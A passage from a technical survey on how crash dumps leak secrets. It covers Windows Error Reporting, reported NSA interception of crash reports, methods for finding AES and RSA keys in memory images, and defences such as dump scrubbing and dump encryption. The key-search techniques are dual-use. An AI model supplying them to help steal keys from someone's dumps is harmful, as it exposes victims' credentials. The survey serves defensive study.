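6. The server matches the file with symbols. A minidump records code addresses but not the names of functions, so the developer gives the service symbol files that translate one into the other. The service's machines, and the staff who administer them, have access to the whole file while this happens.

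7. The server groups the report with others that seem to have the same cause, usually because they failed at the same place in the code. One bug may produce thousands of reports, and the grouping lets engineers see which bugs are most common.

8. The service stores the result for the developer's staff. BugSplat's *Crash Reporting with Google Crashpad* advertises putting it "somewhere your whole team can read it".

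By the last step, every engineer on a team may be able to read a key from a customer's computer, even though none of them could have logged in to that computer. They mostly need the list of function calls, but the memory sent with it helps with harder bugs. A developer who keeps that memory has to store the secrets too or find a way to remove them first.

### What Windows Error Reporting sends and keeps

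WER reduces the risk by sending as little data as it can. Glerum and colleagues describe a four-stage exchange. The computer first sends a short label for the crash, made up mainly of the program's name and version, the module that failed, the position of the failing instruction and the type of error. If Microsoft already has enough data about that crash, the exchange ends there, as it did for over 90% of reports. Otherwise, the computer checks what data Microsoft wants, uploads it in a compressed file, then signals that it has finished and checks for a fix.

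Microsoft decides how much memory that file contains. A programmer who cannot solve a bug from minidumps can mark its label for more data, and WER then requests that data from the next computers that crash in the same way. It can request the full memory of the process, minidumps of related processes, named files or Windows settings. In one sample, 1,503 labels had requests for additional full memory dumps. By default, WER tried to collect only three dumps per label every 30 days, but one team collected 100,000 for a single label while investigating programs that had stopped responding.

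System crashes followed the same pattern. Windows XP saved only a small dump by default. If Microsoft then wanted more data, the same crash might never recur. Windows Vista saved a complete kernel dump every time and extracted the small one from it after restarting. This helped debugging, but it also put a larger file, with more secrets in it, on the machine even if Microsoft never asked for it.

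Microsoft kept the uploaded files for up to six months. Its programmers could use them, and so could more than 700 other companies that had joined a free programme to receive reports about their own software. Microsoft's rules on how its staff could use the data offered limited protection, because someone who broke the rules could still use any key they copied.

Windows Error Reporting's consent requests defaulted to "no". Vista added an option to agree once to all future reports, and the share of errors that users reported rose from 40–50% on XP to 70–80%. The additional reports improved Microsoft's statistics, but users who agreed in advance could not know what would be in memory when a program crashed.

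Today, Windows 10 and 11 divide the data they send into required and optional. Required data includes a record that a crash produced a dump, but sending the dump itself needs further permission, such as the user's choice to send optional data, according to Microsoft's *Diagnostics, feedback, and privacy in Windows*. Microsoft warns that the memory in a dump "may unintentionally include parts of a file you were using". It collects some kinds of optional data from only a small sample of devices. It does not use the contents of crash dumps to personalise advertising or tips. The page sets no limit on how long Microsoft keeps a dump.

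The warning about files is realistic. For *Windows Error Reporting* (2017), Marinho typed text into the editor Notepad++ on a default installation of Windows 10 and crashed the program. WER produced a heap dump, and a basic tool for listing readable text found the typed words in it. Marinho also recovered clear-text passwords from WER dumps of some password managers. Enpass, one of these managers, issued a fix.

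### The NSA and Windows crash reports

In late December 2013, Der Spiegel's *Inside TAO-Tailored Access Operations* described internal US National Security Agency (NSA) documents about the agency's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations. The unit could enter a target computer's identifier, such as its IP address, into a database. Agents then received a notice each time Windows crashed on that computer and prompted the user to report the problem. One presentation suggested that the agency used XKeyscore, its system for searching intercepted internet traffic, to find the crash reports.

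The presentation called this a "neat way" to gain "passive access", which meant capturing what the computer sent without altering it. The reports could reveal weaknesses that the unit might later use to install spyware. The agents had also made a joke version of Microsoft's error window with the warning "This information may be intercepted by a foreign sigint system" ("sigint" means signals intelligence).

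Der Spiegel thought the method had little practical importance, and its article describes preparation for a break-in. Time's *The TAO of the NSA* went further and reported that the unit breaks into Windows computers by scouring crash reports. Der Spiegel's article does not mention the NSA reading memory dumps or recovering keys from them.

The design of WER at the time suggests why. The first of its four stages was unencrypted, but it carried the label and no memory contents. The later stages, including the upload of the dump, were encrypted. Glerum and colleagues had defended the unencrypted first stage in 2009, saying that it "does not transmit customer data" and that unencrypted requests took the servers the least work to answer. Someone who only listened to the traffic would have learned which program had failed, its version and the instruction where it failed, but not the contents of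 the dump.

That information was still worth protecting. An attacker can use the address on the network traffic to link the label to a particular organisation or computer, and an old version number to choose which known flaws to try. A crash can also be a sign of a flaw that nobody has found yet. Microsoft knew this, because one of its teams had spent five years searching WER reports for attacks on unknown vulnerabilities.

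Alex Watson, director of security research at the security company Websense, told IT World Canada that the unencrypted reports were "like having blueprints" for an attacker. Websense found that the traffic covered more than crashes. Plugging in an iPhone, for example, sent Microsoft the device's identifier and manufacturer, according to TechCentral.ie's *Unencrypted Windows crash reports a ‘significant advantage’ for hackers, spies*. Softpedia's *Windows Error Reports Leak Target Computer Information to Hackers* quotes Websense as also listing failed updates and, in some cases, timeouts between computers on the same network.

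Watson said that some of these reports were sent without prompting the user. This is hard to reconcile with the 2009 paper's statement that WER reports errors only with consent. Users or administrators may have agreed once to all reports, which would partly explain the difference. Even so, many organisations were unknowingly describing their equipment to anyone on the network path.

Microsoft then encrypted the first stage too. Microsoft's *The first stage of the WER protocol is not SSL encrypted* calls the update a precaution and says that WER already encrypted all personally identifiable information. The updated files date from late January 2014, about a month after the disclosure. The update covers Windows Vista, Windows 7 and their server counterparts, but not Windows XP, which Websense had also named as affected.

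### The OpenVPN story

A more serious claim concerns OpenVPN, a program that encrypts internet traffic. *Decrypting VPN traffic via crashdumps* (2024), a blog post, recounts conversations about events in Syria around 2011. According to the post, the activist group Telecomix discovered how Blue Coat Systems, a maker of network filtering equipment, was "likely able" to decrypt OpenVPN traffic. In the attack it describes, someone could crash OpenVPN remotely, Windows would send Microsoft an unencrypted dump containing the session keys, and the equipment could intercept the dump.

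The post gives no source for the crash or for an intercepted dump, so the story is second-hand. It also conflicts with Microsoft's 2009 paper, according to which WER sent a dump over an encrypted connection, and only if the user had consented and Microsoft had asked for more data about that particular crash. A default minidump, which omits most of the heap, might well have missed the session keys.

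Each of these obstacles could have been overcome. The equipment might have been able to intercept encrypted connections, for instance, and Microsoft might have requested full dumps of a crash it had not seen before. When Marinho tried intercepting the encrypted connection in 2017, Windows refused to upload the report, but he tested Windows 10, and an older version might have behaved differently. An attacker who can crash a program and read its crash reports can choose when to copy its memory. But without a record of the crash or the traffic, the Syrian case is weak evidence that anyone has done this.

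### Turning uploads off or redirecting them

Administrators can control Windows Error Reporting (WER) through Group Policy, which applies settings to all of an organisation's computers. Developers can also limit what WER collects from their own programs.

| Control | Who uses it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disable Windows Error Reporting | Administrator | WER sends no reports |
| Consent level | Administrator | Sets how often Windows asks before sending |
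| Limit Dump Collection | Administrator | WER sends only kernel minidumps and triage dumps of applications |
| Corporate Error Reporting | Administrator | Reports go to the organisation's own server |
| `WerAddExcludedApplication` | Developer | WER ignores crashes of the named program |
| `WerRegisterExcludedMemoryBlock` | Developer | WER leaves one region of memory out of the dump (Windows 10 and later) |

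Microsoft's *Manage Privacy* covers setting the consent level, disabling WER and redirecting reports. The setting that limits dumps is newer and works on Windows 10 from version 1909, according to Microsoft's *Windows Error Reporting and Windows diagnostics enablement guidance*. It stops full and heap dumps, the files most likely to hold long-lived keys, from leaving the machine, but a small dump can still hold a key from the stack.

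The Center for Internet Security (CIS), which publishes widely used security settings, recommends this limit in a benchmark that Tenable reproduces as *18.10.16.6 Ensure 'Limit Dump Collection' is set to 'Enabled'*. In another benchmark on Tenable, CIS advises turning off reports to Microsoft altogether on managed company computers. CIS sees "no benefit to the corporation" in sending them, because the company's own IT staff should deal with the error.

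That goes too far. In 2009, WER directed users to a software update for 47% of kernel crash reports. Without this help, a company's IT staff would have had to find those fixes themselves. Giving it up is probably still worth it for a machine that handles valuable keys. For an ordinary office computer, limiting the size of the dumps seems a better compromise.

Redirecting reports keeps the diagnostic data, but any secrets in them are then stored on a server inside the organisation. Glerum and colleagues explain that administrators can pass some or all of the redirected reports on to Microsoft. Administrators can also prevent employees from opting out of reporting. *Configure Error Reporting* reproduces an older version of the policy, which stores reports at a shared network location and lets the next administrator who logs on to the computer send them to Microsoft. An organisation that redirects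 reports for secrecy would therefore need to control who can forward them and who can open that location.

Blocking uploads at the firewall can leave WER's files on the disk, because by default WER deletes them after it has sent them. Marinho found a leftover dump while investigating a suspicious message on a company computer. Windows may have refused to send the report because the company's network inspected encrypted traffic. Marinho pointed out that an intruder with enough privileges could read such files, and so could the next employee to use the machine, even if the company had deleted the previous user's folder.

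None of the Windows policies controls a crash reporter that comes with an application. If a program includes Crashpad, its developer chooses the server that receives the dumps, so a company that has turned WER off may still be sending memory to several software vendors. To stop this, the administrator has to look for a setting in each program or block the vendor's server. The developer can give Crashpad the address of a private server, or leave the address out so that the dumps stay on the machine where the crash happened.

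## Finding keys in dumps and removing them (1998 to 2020)

Before a program can remove a key from a dump, it has to find the key among gigabytes of unlabelled bytes. An attacker who has stolen the dump faces the same task, and most known search methods come from research into attacks. Some kinds of key are very easy to find, but others are nearly impossible to recognize without something to test them on, which gives the attacker an advantage over the people trying to clean the dump.

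### Searching for randomness

In *Playing ‘Hide and Seek’ with Stored Keys*, Shamir and van Someren (1999) proposed looking for keys by their randomness. Text, program code and tables of numbers use some byte values far more often than others, whereas a good key is random. A person can spot the difference in a picture of the memory, where random data looks like noise, or a program can score each stretch of bytes for randomness.

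A common score is Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the byte values are spread. A long random file scores close to 8 bits per byte, but a 32-byte key can score at most 5 because it contains at most 32 different values. A typical random key has about 30 different values and scores about 4.9, while 32 characters of English usually score between 3 and 4, so the test separates keys from text fairly well.

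The test does not separate keys from other data that looks random, such as encrypted network traffic, hashes and compressed files. If such data makes up 1% of a 100 GB dump, about a billion starting positions would pass. An attacker can try a billion candidates, but a cleaning tool has to decide which of them are keys, and the test gives it no further information for doing so.

### The structure of an expanded AES key

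*Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, 2008) introduced a much more precise test for AES keys. Memory chips keep their contents for a few seconds or longer after losing power, so a thief can restart a stolen laptop and copy what is left in memory, but some of the bits will be wrong. To cope with these errors, the researchers searched for the key schedule instead of the key.

For a 128-bit key, the schedule has 11 round keys, or 176 bytes, and many programs keep all of it in memory for speed. It consists of 44 four-byte words, w[0] to w[43]. The first four are the key itself, and two rules give the rest:

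- If i is not a multiple of 4, w[i] = w[i−4] XOR w[i−1].
- If i is a multiple of 4, w[i] = w[i−4] XOR core(w[i−1]).

XOR compares two words bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The core function rotates a word's bytes, replaces each byte using a fixed table, and XORs one of them with a constant that changes with each round key.

The first 16 bytes of the schedule therefore determine the other 160, which contain 1,280 bits. A random 176-byte block follows the rules with a probability of 1 in 2^1280. A 100 GB dump has about 10^11 positions where a schedule could start, so the expected number of false matches is 10^11 divided by 2^1280. A search can stop long before it has checked all 40 derived words:

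| Derived words checked | Bits checked | Expected false matches in 100 GB of random data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 23 |
| 2 | 64 | 5 × 10^−9 |
| 4 | 128 | 3 × 10^−28 |
| 40 | 1,280 | 5 × 10^−375 |

For AES-256, the first 32 bytes of the 240-byte key schedule determine the other 208, so a full match by chance is even less likely.

Two members of the group, Heninger and Feldman (2008), released *AESKeyFinder 1.0*, a program that does this search. At each byte of the memory image, the program treats the next 176 or 240 bytes as a schedule. It works out what each word should be from the words around it, counts the bits that differ, and prints the key if the total is below a limit the user can set.

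The program also skips blocks in which many bytes repeat, because a search that tolerates many errors could mistake them for a damaged key schedule. A block of zeros, for example, breaks the AES-128 rules in only 160 of the 1,280 bits, compared with about 640 for random bytes. A crash dump is normally an exact copy of memory, so someone searching one can require a perfect match.

Halderman and colleagues used the method in an automated attack on BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, that took about 25 minutes on a laptop with 2 GB of memory. They also recovered keys from closed-source programs without reverse engineering them. In some cases they recovered part of a key schedule after another program had reused and partly overwritten the memory, and a dump can contain such fragments too.

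Their search relies on the schedule being in one continuous piece and in the byte order of the AES specification, so it has to be adapted for libraries that store their round keys differently.

### Bare keys and RSA keys

An unexpanded 256-bit AES key is 32 random bytes. Any 32 bytes form a valid AES-256 key, so a validity check cannot distinguish a key from other data. Private keys for the most common elliptic-curve signatures are also 32-byte numbers with no internal pattern. A dump may hold an unexpanded key because the program crashed before expanding it, kept the original for later use, or freed the buffer without clearing it.

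Someone who has a file encrypted with the key can still find the key by trying the bytes at each position in the dump until some decrypt the file correctly. Halderman and colleagues calculated that a 1 GB image gives at most 2^28 candidates, about 268 million, if the key starts at a multiple of four bytes. A 100 GB dump gives about 25 billion, which a computer testing ten million keys a second would finish in 42 minutes. A cleaning tool usually has no encrypted file to test against, and giving it one for every key on the machine would be difficult.

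RSA private keys are easier to find because they are longer and have a mathematical structure and a written format. An RSA private key contains two large prime numbers whose product, the modulus, is public. Shamir and van Someren suggested multiplying neighbouring blocks of memory to check whether the product is the modulus. *All Your Private Keys are Belong to Us*, first published in 2006 and since revised, describes another technique for extracting RSA keys from memory dumps, and lists its uses as including malware analysis, forensics and attacks on the private keys of web servers and VPNs.

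Programs usually store RSA keys in a standard binary format, and Halderman and colleagues compared three ways of finding it in the memory of an Apache web server:

| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| The public modulus, which anyone can get by connecting to the server | Several matches, all of them copies of the server's public or private key |
| A standard code that identifies RSA key objects | Only false matches |
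| The opening bytes of the format: 30 in hexadecimal, then 02 01 00 02 a few bytes later | Several copies of the private key and no false matches |

The last search does not require knowing the key, so a cleaning tool could use it as easily as an attacker could. But it finds only encoded copies. A cryptography library also holds the key as a set of separate numbers, and erasing the encoded copy would leave those behind.

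### Why credential scanners miss keys

Companies use credential scanners mainly to catch passwords and keys left in source code and documents. A typical scanner extracts readable text from a file and compares it with a list of patterns. A pattern may be a fixed prefix (such as "AKIA", which begins many Amazon access keys), a header (such as "BEGIN PRIVATE KEY"), or a label in front of a value (such as "password="). Some scanners also flag strings that look unusually random.

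The scanner discards a raw binary key in the first step, before comparing it with any pattern. Only 95 of the 256 possible byte values are printable ASCII characters, so the probability that all 32 bytes of a random key are printable is (95/256)^32, or about 2 in 100 trillion. If the same key is in a configuration file, it will probably be in Base64, which represents binary data as text, so the scanner will at least have a random-looking string of 44 characters to check. But the program has to decode that string before it can use the key, and scanners miss the decoded copy.

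Scanners can also miss secrets stored as text. Many Windows programs store text with two bytes per character, and a scanner that expects one byte will read it as single letters separated by zeros. A token may be in memory without the label that a search pattern depends on. In a dump of physical memory, neighbouring pages may belong to different programs, so a password that crosses a page boundary can be split between two distant parts of the file.

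A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a dump holds no binary keys. For instance, Microsoft's scanners found nothing in a 2021 crash dump that the company later thought had contained a signing key. Adding the AES schedule test could improve scanners with almost no false matches.

### Secrets in leaked browser crash reports

*Crashing Privacy* (Satvat and Saxena, 2018) gives the results of a simple text search of 2,493,278 crash reports, sent over six years by users of one major, unnamed browser. The collection had been public in partly anonymised form until someone reported that it contained sensitive data.

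In each report, Satvat searched the address of the web page open when the browser crashed and the user's comment on the crash for keywords such as "password=" and "please contact me". The searches found 21,298 session and token IDs, which can give access to an account without a password. They also found 9,139 email addresses and just over 621 passwords. If each came from a separate report, one report in every 117 contained a session or token ID and one in every 4,000 contained a password.

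Some websites put login details in the page address, so if the browser crashed while such a page was open, the crash report sent those details to the browser's developer. Some users also typed a password into the report's comment because they wanted help with a site.

The counts are estimates because Satvat, for ethical reasons, used automated queries instead of reading the records by hand. Keyword searches miss secrets with unusual labels and may match harmless text. The study lists 7,731 email addresses from comments and 1,462 from page addresses, which add up to 9,193, so two digits in its reported total may be swapped. Satvat could not check whether the session IDs still worked.

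A more important limit is that none of these secrets came from a memory dump. The study shows that crash reports can leak passwords even if they contain no memory, but it cannot show how often minidumps contain passwords.

Satvat also wrote a filter that runs on the user's computer before it sends the report. The filter searches for words such as "password" and "session" and masks the four characters that follow. In a test on 500 page addresses containing session IDs and 500 comments containing passwords, it masked part of every secret, but it also removed useful information from 40 of the addresses. It can damage comments too. If a user writes that a "saved password" no longer works, the filter masks the four characters after "password".

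Masking four characters is not enough. One of the study's examples is a token of 32 hexadecimal digits, and hiding four of them leaves only 65,536 possibilities. An attacker could try them all unless the website limited attempts. The test also used records already known to contain a session ID or password, so it could not measure how many secrets the keyword list would miss in ordinary reports.

### Marking secrets in the program

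A programmer who knows where the secrets are can mark them, so that no tool has to search for them later. Broadwell, Harren and Sastry (2003) built Scrash, a system that does most of this marking automatically for C programs.

1. The programmer adds the word `$sensitive` to any variable that will hold a secret, or uses a prepared file that marks everything certain functions read, such as keyboard input.

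2. An analysis tool follows the assignments in the source code and marks every other variable that might receive a copy.

3. Scrash rewrites the program so that marked data goes into a separate region of memory. Marked local variables go onto a second stack, and the ordinary stack keeps the chain of function calls and the unmarked variables.

4. After a crash, a cleaning program finds the separate region in the core file and overwrites it.

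The cleaning program locates every region before it overwrites anything. Otherwise an attacker could plant a false marker earlier in the file and make the program erase the real marker, leaving the secrets in place. The prototype cleans the core file after the system has written all of it, so the secrets are on the disk for a time. Broadwell and colleagues suggested building the cleaning into the operating system to avoid this.

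They tested Scrash on the OpenSSH client, a program for logging in to other computers. When they crashed the ordinary client, the core file contained the password "abracadabra". With Scrash, the password was in the separate region, and the cleaning program removed every occurrence of it. The changes slowed a 100 MB file copy by 6%, from 20.51 to 21.71 seconds. A program written as a worst case, which made about 657 million function calls, slowed by 22%.

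How much engineers lose depends on how far the marks spread. They reached 10% of the stack variables in J-Pilot, an organiser for handheld computers, 24% in a calendar program and 59% in the OpenSSH client, where 97.8% of requests for heap memory were for sensitive data. Broadwell and colleagues argue that the small remainder, which describes the state of the connection, is more useful for debugging than the data passing through it. This seems right for a bug in the connection logic, but if particular bytes in the data caused the crash, the cleaned file would not contain them. Engineers would still have the call chain and the pointers to the erased data.

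Some of the spread came from the tools. OpenSSH requests all its heap memory through a single function, so Scrash at first treated the whole heap as sensitive. The researchers had to replace that function before Scrash could separate sensitive data from the rest.

Scrash has a serious gap for cryptographic keys because it cannot rewrite an already compiled library. If a program passes its key to such a library, the expanded key schedule stays outside the separate region. Broadwell and colleagues proposed recompiling libraries and treating everything passed to them as sensitive, but had not done so. Scrash also leaves the registers in the core file, so it would not remove the copies that Patocka later found in vector registers. Nor does it try to prevent inference from the data that remains. For example, if a program takes one path only when a password starts with a lower-case letter, the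 call chain may reveal that the password starts with one.

Windows has a simpler kind of marking that needs no compiler changes. A program passes a memory block's address and size to Microsoft's *WerRegisterExcludedMemoryBlock* function, and WER leaves that block out of its reports without changing the rest of the dump. The size is in bytes, whereas `MADV_DONTDUMP` on Linux covers whole pages.

The call can fail, for example if WER cannot allocate enough memory, so the program should check the result before putting a key in the block. Microsoft's *WerUnregisterExcludedMemoryBlock* function makes WER include the block again, so a program should erase the key before calling it. The exclusion applies only to WER reports, so a program that uses Crashpad needs other protection.

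Other WER functions add data to a report. Microsoft's *How can I include/exclude specific memory blocks in user-mode crash dumps?* (2018) describes one for multi-process programs that adds a dump of a second process when the first one crashes. A developer who had moved keys into a separate process to protect them could undo that protection by registering that process with this function.

Like `MADV_DONTDUMP`, the Windows exclusion does not cover copies the programmer did not know about. If a library's key schedule is still in the dump, AESKeyFinder can recover the key from it even though the original buffer was excluded.

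Developers can look for the copies by experiment. *Understanding Data Lifetime via Whole System Simulation*, by Chow, Pfaff and colleagues, describes TaintBochs, which simulates a whole computer system and tracks sensitive data as it spreads. A developer could use such a tool to decide what to exclude from a dump. But the results cover only code that ran during the test, and a crash may well happen in code that rarely runs.

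### Removing data without marks

The simplest alternative is to search the finished dump and overwrite anything that looks sensitive. *Knowledge & Learning-based Adaptable System for Sensitive Information Identification and Handling* (Kaul, Kesarwani and colleagues, 2021) describes KLASSIFI, an IBM system that does this for companies that share large dumps with software suppliers. It extracts text from the dump, searches it using word lists, patterns and machine-learning classifiers, and then overwrites, hashes or encrypts the matches. It leaves page headers and other control data alone, so debugging tools can still open the file.

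KLASSIFI also lets users define rules that depend on context, such as treating a zip code as sensitive only if a person's gender appears nearby. For mainframe memory dumps, the system first gathers each application's scattered pages, which reduces the problem of secrets split between pages.

Kaul and colleagues focused mainly on speed, because customers told them that existing tools could take a couple of days on a very large dump. KLASSIFI processed 128 GB in about 80 minutes using 16 threads. If it is running out of time, it can erase a whole group of data as soon as it finds one sensitive item there, or erase groups without checking them, which makes the dump safer but less useful to engineers.

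KLASSIFI's accuracy is much less certain. Kaul and colleagues knew of no benchmark for such tools and measured the speed on artificial dumps. They also ran a real system dump through KLASSIFI and then through a tool already in commercial use, which found nothing more. This is modest evidence, because both tools could miss the same things. The built-in categories Kaul and colleagues mention, such as card numbers, names and email addresses, are all text, so a binary key would probably stay in the file.

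Hashing is also a poor way to hide short numbers. A US social security number has nine digits, so someone could hash all one billion possibilities and look for a match. KLASSIFI can list every sensitive item it found, which helps users correct its mistakes. That list would be more convenient for a thief than the original dump, and Kaul and colleagues say it needs the same access controls.

*Better Bug Reporting With Better Privacy* (Castro, Costa and Martin, 2008) describes a system built at Microsoft Research. When a program crashes, the system sends the developer a made-up input that causes the same crash, without sending any of the program's memory.

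1. While the program runs, the system records its inputs, such as documents and network messages.

2. After a crash, the system runs the program again on the recorded input and logs each instruction.

3. From the log, it works out the conditions that an input must meet to make the program follow the same path. If the program checked that the first byte was "G", for example, the new input must also start with "G".

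4. A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, produces a new input, and the system sends that to the developer.

In one example, a web server crashes because a customer's request is too long for a 20-byte buffer. The request includes a name, a product and a credit card number, and a Windows XP error report on the crash contained all three. The new input is "GET " followed by zeros. It reveals that the original started with those four characters and that none of the next 21 was a space or a line break. The researchers measure this as 32.2 bits of information, with 8 for each of the first four characters and about 0.01 for each of the others.

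The system also produced reports for crashes in five real programs. One crash, in Microsoft Word, was caused by a confidential 2.48 MB document. Word's own text-recovery tool extracted 28,295 words from the original but only three formatting terms from the substitute document. The report was 5.1 KB after compression and took about 90 seconds to generate. The other four reports took 10 seconds or less.

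This is more useful to engineers than most dumps, because they can repeat the crash and follow it step by step. It works only if the input determines what happens, so a bug that depends on thread timing may not recur. The prototype also did not yet include the low-overhead recording that the system would need in everyday use, and most of the test crashes were known security flaws, for which triggering inputs were easy to obtain.

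The percentages in the results can mislead when the secret is short. The Word report revealed only 0.19% of the document's bits, but that is about 38,000 bits, and an AES-256 key has 256. The researchers found no user text in the report, so this document was probably safe. A program that reads a key as input would be riskier. When a program uses input bytes to calculate a memory address, the prototype normally requires the new input to give the same address. Software that expands an AES key with a lookup table calculates addresses from bytes of the key and the key schedule, so the conditions would fix the whole key and the "new" input would contain it.

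Ding, Hu and colleagues (2020) returned to cleaning the dump itself in *Desensitization*, but their tool selects what to keep instead of what to remove. It keeps the data that engineers need to understand a bug or an attack and removes everything else before the report leaves the user's computer. According to Kaul and colleagues, this data includes pointers, the heap's bookkeeping data and the chains of code addresses that attackers use to take control of a program.

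In slides on the tool, Ding and colleagues reject marking by hand as slow and specific to each program, pattern searches as error-prone, and input recording as too demanding. They also cite Satvat's counts as a reason to clean crash reports, although the secrets counted were in page addresses and comments, not in memory.

A filter that keeps pointers and erases all other values should work very well against keys. On a 64-bit system, an eight-byte value is a valid pointer only if it points to memory the process is using. Even if the process uses 100 GB, a random value has only about 5 chances in a billion of pointing to that memory. A 32-byte key contains four such values, so the filter would almost always erase the whole key and its key schedule, without having to recognise either.

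An engineer could still see how objects in memory refer to each other and whether the heap or the stack was damaged, which should be enough for many memory errors. This information is less useful if the bug came from a wrong number or unexpected text, because the filter would probably have erased that value. The tool also has to recognise the evidence correctly. In an article by Georgia Tech, where the tool was developed, Ding said that its security model relies on the guarantees of earlier detection methods. The researchers made it modular so that they could add newer ones.

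### One key under each method

A single crash shows the differences most clearly. Suppose a C program reads an AES-256 key from a file and passes it to a precompiled cryptography library, which expands the key using a lookup table. The program then crashes while processing the decrypted contents of another file. The programmer has marked only the buffer that holds the key.

| Method | The key's buffer | The schedule in the library | The decrypted file | What engineers can use |
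|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows exclusion | Removed | Remains | Remains | The rest of the dump, unchanged |
| Scrash | Removed | Remains | Removed only if the analysis links it to the key | Call chain, pointers and unmarked variables |
| Substitute input | The new input contains the key | Anyone with the key can recreate it | Anyone with the key and the encrypted file can read it | A crash they can repeat and follow step by step |
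| Desensitization | Probably removed | Probably removed | Mostly removed, except what the tool treats as evidence | Pointers, heap bookkeeping and signs of an attack |
| KLASSIFI | Remains | Remains | Loses the kinds of text it recognises | Nearly everything else |

Only Desensitization, which keeps just what engineers need, is likely to remove both copies of the key. When it overlooks something, engineers usually lose a clue, whereas an oversight by a pattern search or a programmer lets the dump leak a secret. For a program that handles valuable keys, losing a clue seems much easier to accept, although a team that regularly cannot solve its crashes may start collecting full dumps again.

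A cleaning tool could also use the attackers' methods. It could search for AES schedules, take the key from the start of each one, look for the same bytes elsewhere in the dump, and overwrite every match. In the example above, this would remove the schedule and the bare copy in the buffer, even if nobody had marked either. It would fail if the dump contained only a bare key or fragments of one, and it would not remove the decrypted file.

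## Encrypting dumps on the machine that crashed (2016 to 2026)

A tool that removes secrets from a dump can miss some or erase data an engineer needs. Encrypting the whole dump avoids both problems because nobody has to work out which bytes are secret. But the crashed machine then needs an encryption key when little of its software still works, and if it keeps that key on the same disk as the dump, anyone who steals the disk can decrypt the dump. Windows and FreeBSD solve this with public-key encryption, VMware with a key server, and Linux with the key of an encrypted disk.

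### The public-key design

In public-key encryption, anyone with the public key can encrypt data, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. RSA, the method that both Windows and FreeBSD use, can encrypt only a few hundred bytes at a time, so the machine encrypts the dump with a small symmetric key and then encrypts that key with RSA.

1. The owner creates an RSA key pair on a trusted computer and copies only the public key to the machines that might crash.

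2. A machine generates a random symmetric key and encrypts a copy of it with the public key. With a 2048-bit RSA key, this wrapped copy takes up 256 bytes, however large the dump is.

3. When the system crashes, the kernel encrypts memory with the symmetric key as it writes the dump, and saves the wrapped copy alongside.

4. The machine restarts and loses the plain symmetric key, which was only in memory. It still has the encrypted dump, the wrapped key and the public key, but cannot decrypt anything with them.

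5. The owner unwraps the symmetric key with the private key on another computer and decrypts the dump there.

IBM and Qualcomm also encrypt dumps, in their case those of protected virtual machines.

### Windows dump encryption and guarded hosts

Windows can encrypt both crash dumps and live dumps taken while the system keeps running. According to Microsoft's *About dump encryption*, Windows generates a new symmetric key for each dump. An administrator sets up the feature in the registry, the Windows settings database, under `HKEY_LOCAL_MACHINE\SYSTEM\CurrentControlSet\Control\CrashControl`.

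| Registry value | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `DumpEncryptionEnabled` | 1 turns encryption on and 0 turns it off |
| `EncryptionCertificates\Certificate.1::PublicKey` | Holds the RSA public key in a Microsoft binary format |
| `EncryptionCertificates\Certificate.1::Thumbprint` | Identifies the certificate, so that the decryption tool can find the matching private key |
| `ForceDumpsDisabled\GuardedHost` | Any value other than 0 turns crash dumps off completely |

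The RSA key must be 2048 bits. If it is missing, in the wrong format or a different size, Windows cannot initialise encryption, so it disables dumps and records event 1207 in the system log. This is safer than writing a plaintext dump that the administrator believes is encrypted, but an administrator who never checks the log may not discover the mistake until a crash produces no dump.

To decrypt a dump, an engineer runs `KernelDumpDecrypt.exe`, which comes with Microsoft's debugging tools, on a computer that has the private key. This produces an ordinary dump file that a debugger can open. The private key should never be on the machine that might crash, because a thief could find it there along with the dump. Under Microsoft's instructions, the administrator creates the certificate on a different machine and exports only its public part.

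Encrypting dumps makes crashes harder to diagnose. Microsoft tells administrators who encrypt dumps to turn off Windows Error Reporting (WER), because it cannot read them. WER then no longer directs administrators to updates that fix known crashes. Windows encrypts only system dumps, so an application that includes Crashpad still writes its minidumps in plaintext.

Microsoft uses dump encryption in guarded fabrics, which are groups of servers running its Hyper-V hypervisor. These servers host "shielded" virtual machines, which are meant to be safe from the servers' own administrators. Before a server can run a shielded machine, a separate Host Guardian Service checks the configuration of the server, but not of the virtual machine. Microsoft calls this check attestation.

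Microsoft's *Troubleshoot guarded hosts* explains how dumps can make a host fail attestation. The attestation service can forbid dumps. If it allows them, the host must encrypt them with an approved key. If the service accepted any key, a host's administrator could install their own public key, crash the server and read the shielded machines' memory from the dump. The fabric's owner approves a key with the command `Add-HgsAttestationDumpPolicy`, listed in Microsoft's *HgsAttestation Module*.

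The service can also reject hosts that leave the hibernation file or the page file unencrypted. Both files hold memory that Windows has written to disk, so they can leak the same secrets as a dump.

### FreeBSD's encrypted kernel dumps

FreeBSD, a free descendant of Berkeley's Unix, added a similar feature to its source code in December 2016 and first released it in FreeBSD 12. The developer Konrad Witaszczyk had begun it as a student project in 2013, according to *EKCD* (2020).

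FreeBSD generates the symmetric key before any crash, usually at startup. The administrator runs `dumpon`, the command that chooses where the kernel will save a dump, and names a public key. As FreeBSD's *Add support for encrypted kernel crash dumps* describes, `dumpon` generates the symmetric key, encrypts it with the public key and passes the result to the kernel. Preparing early makes the dump more reliable, since a crashing kernel may no longer be able to allocate memory. In a FreeBSD design review, one developer called allocation "highly undesirable in the dumping path".

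After the restart, a program called `savecore` copies the encrypted dump and the wrapped key into two files, such as `vmcore_encrypted.0` and `key.0`. The owner moves both to the computer that holds the private key and decrypts the dump with `decryptcore`. The dump's header stays in plaintext and includes the kernel's crash message, so someone who steals the dump could learn roughly why the machine failed.

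An administrator can make FreeBSD write several dumps without restarting, all encrypted with the same symmetric key. Before each dump, the kernel replaces the initialisation vector, a value that varies the cipher's output, with a hash of the previous one, so that each dump is encrypted differently. This is essential with a cipher such as ChaCha20, which XORs the data with a random-looking stream of bytes. If two dumps used the same stream, a thief could XOR the files together to cancel it out and see where memory had changed between them.

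FreeBSD made ChaCha20 the default cipher for encrypted dumps in 2019. It had started with AES-256 in a mode that works only on whole blocks of data. The change made it possible to compress an encrypted dump, according to *History log of /freebsd/sbin/decryptcore/decryptcore.c*.

The design keeps a dump secret but does not protect it from tampering. According to the copy of the *dumpon* manual page in CheriBSD, a research version of FreeBSD, the recipient cannot tell whether a dump is intact or where it came from. With ChaCha20, flipping a bit in the encrypted file flips the same bit in the decrypted dump. An attacker could also forge an entire dump, since encrypting one requires only the public key. An engineer should therefore treat an encrypted dump from a suspect machine as carefully as any other file from it.

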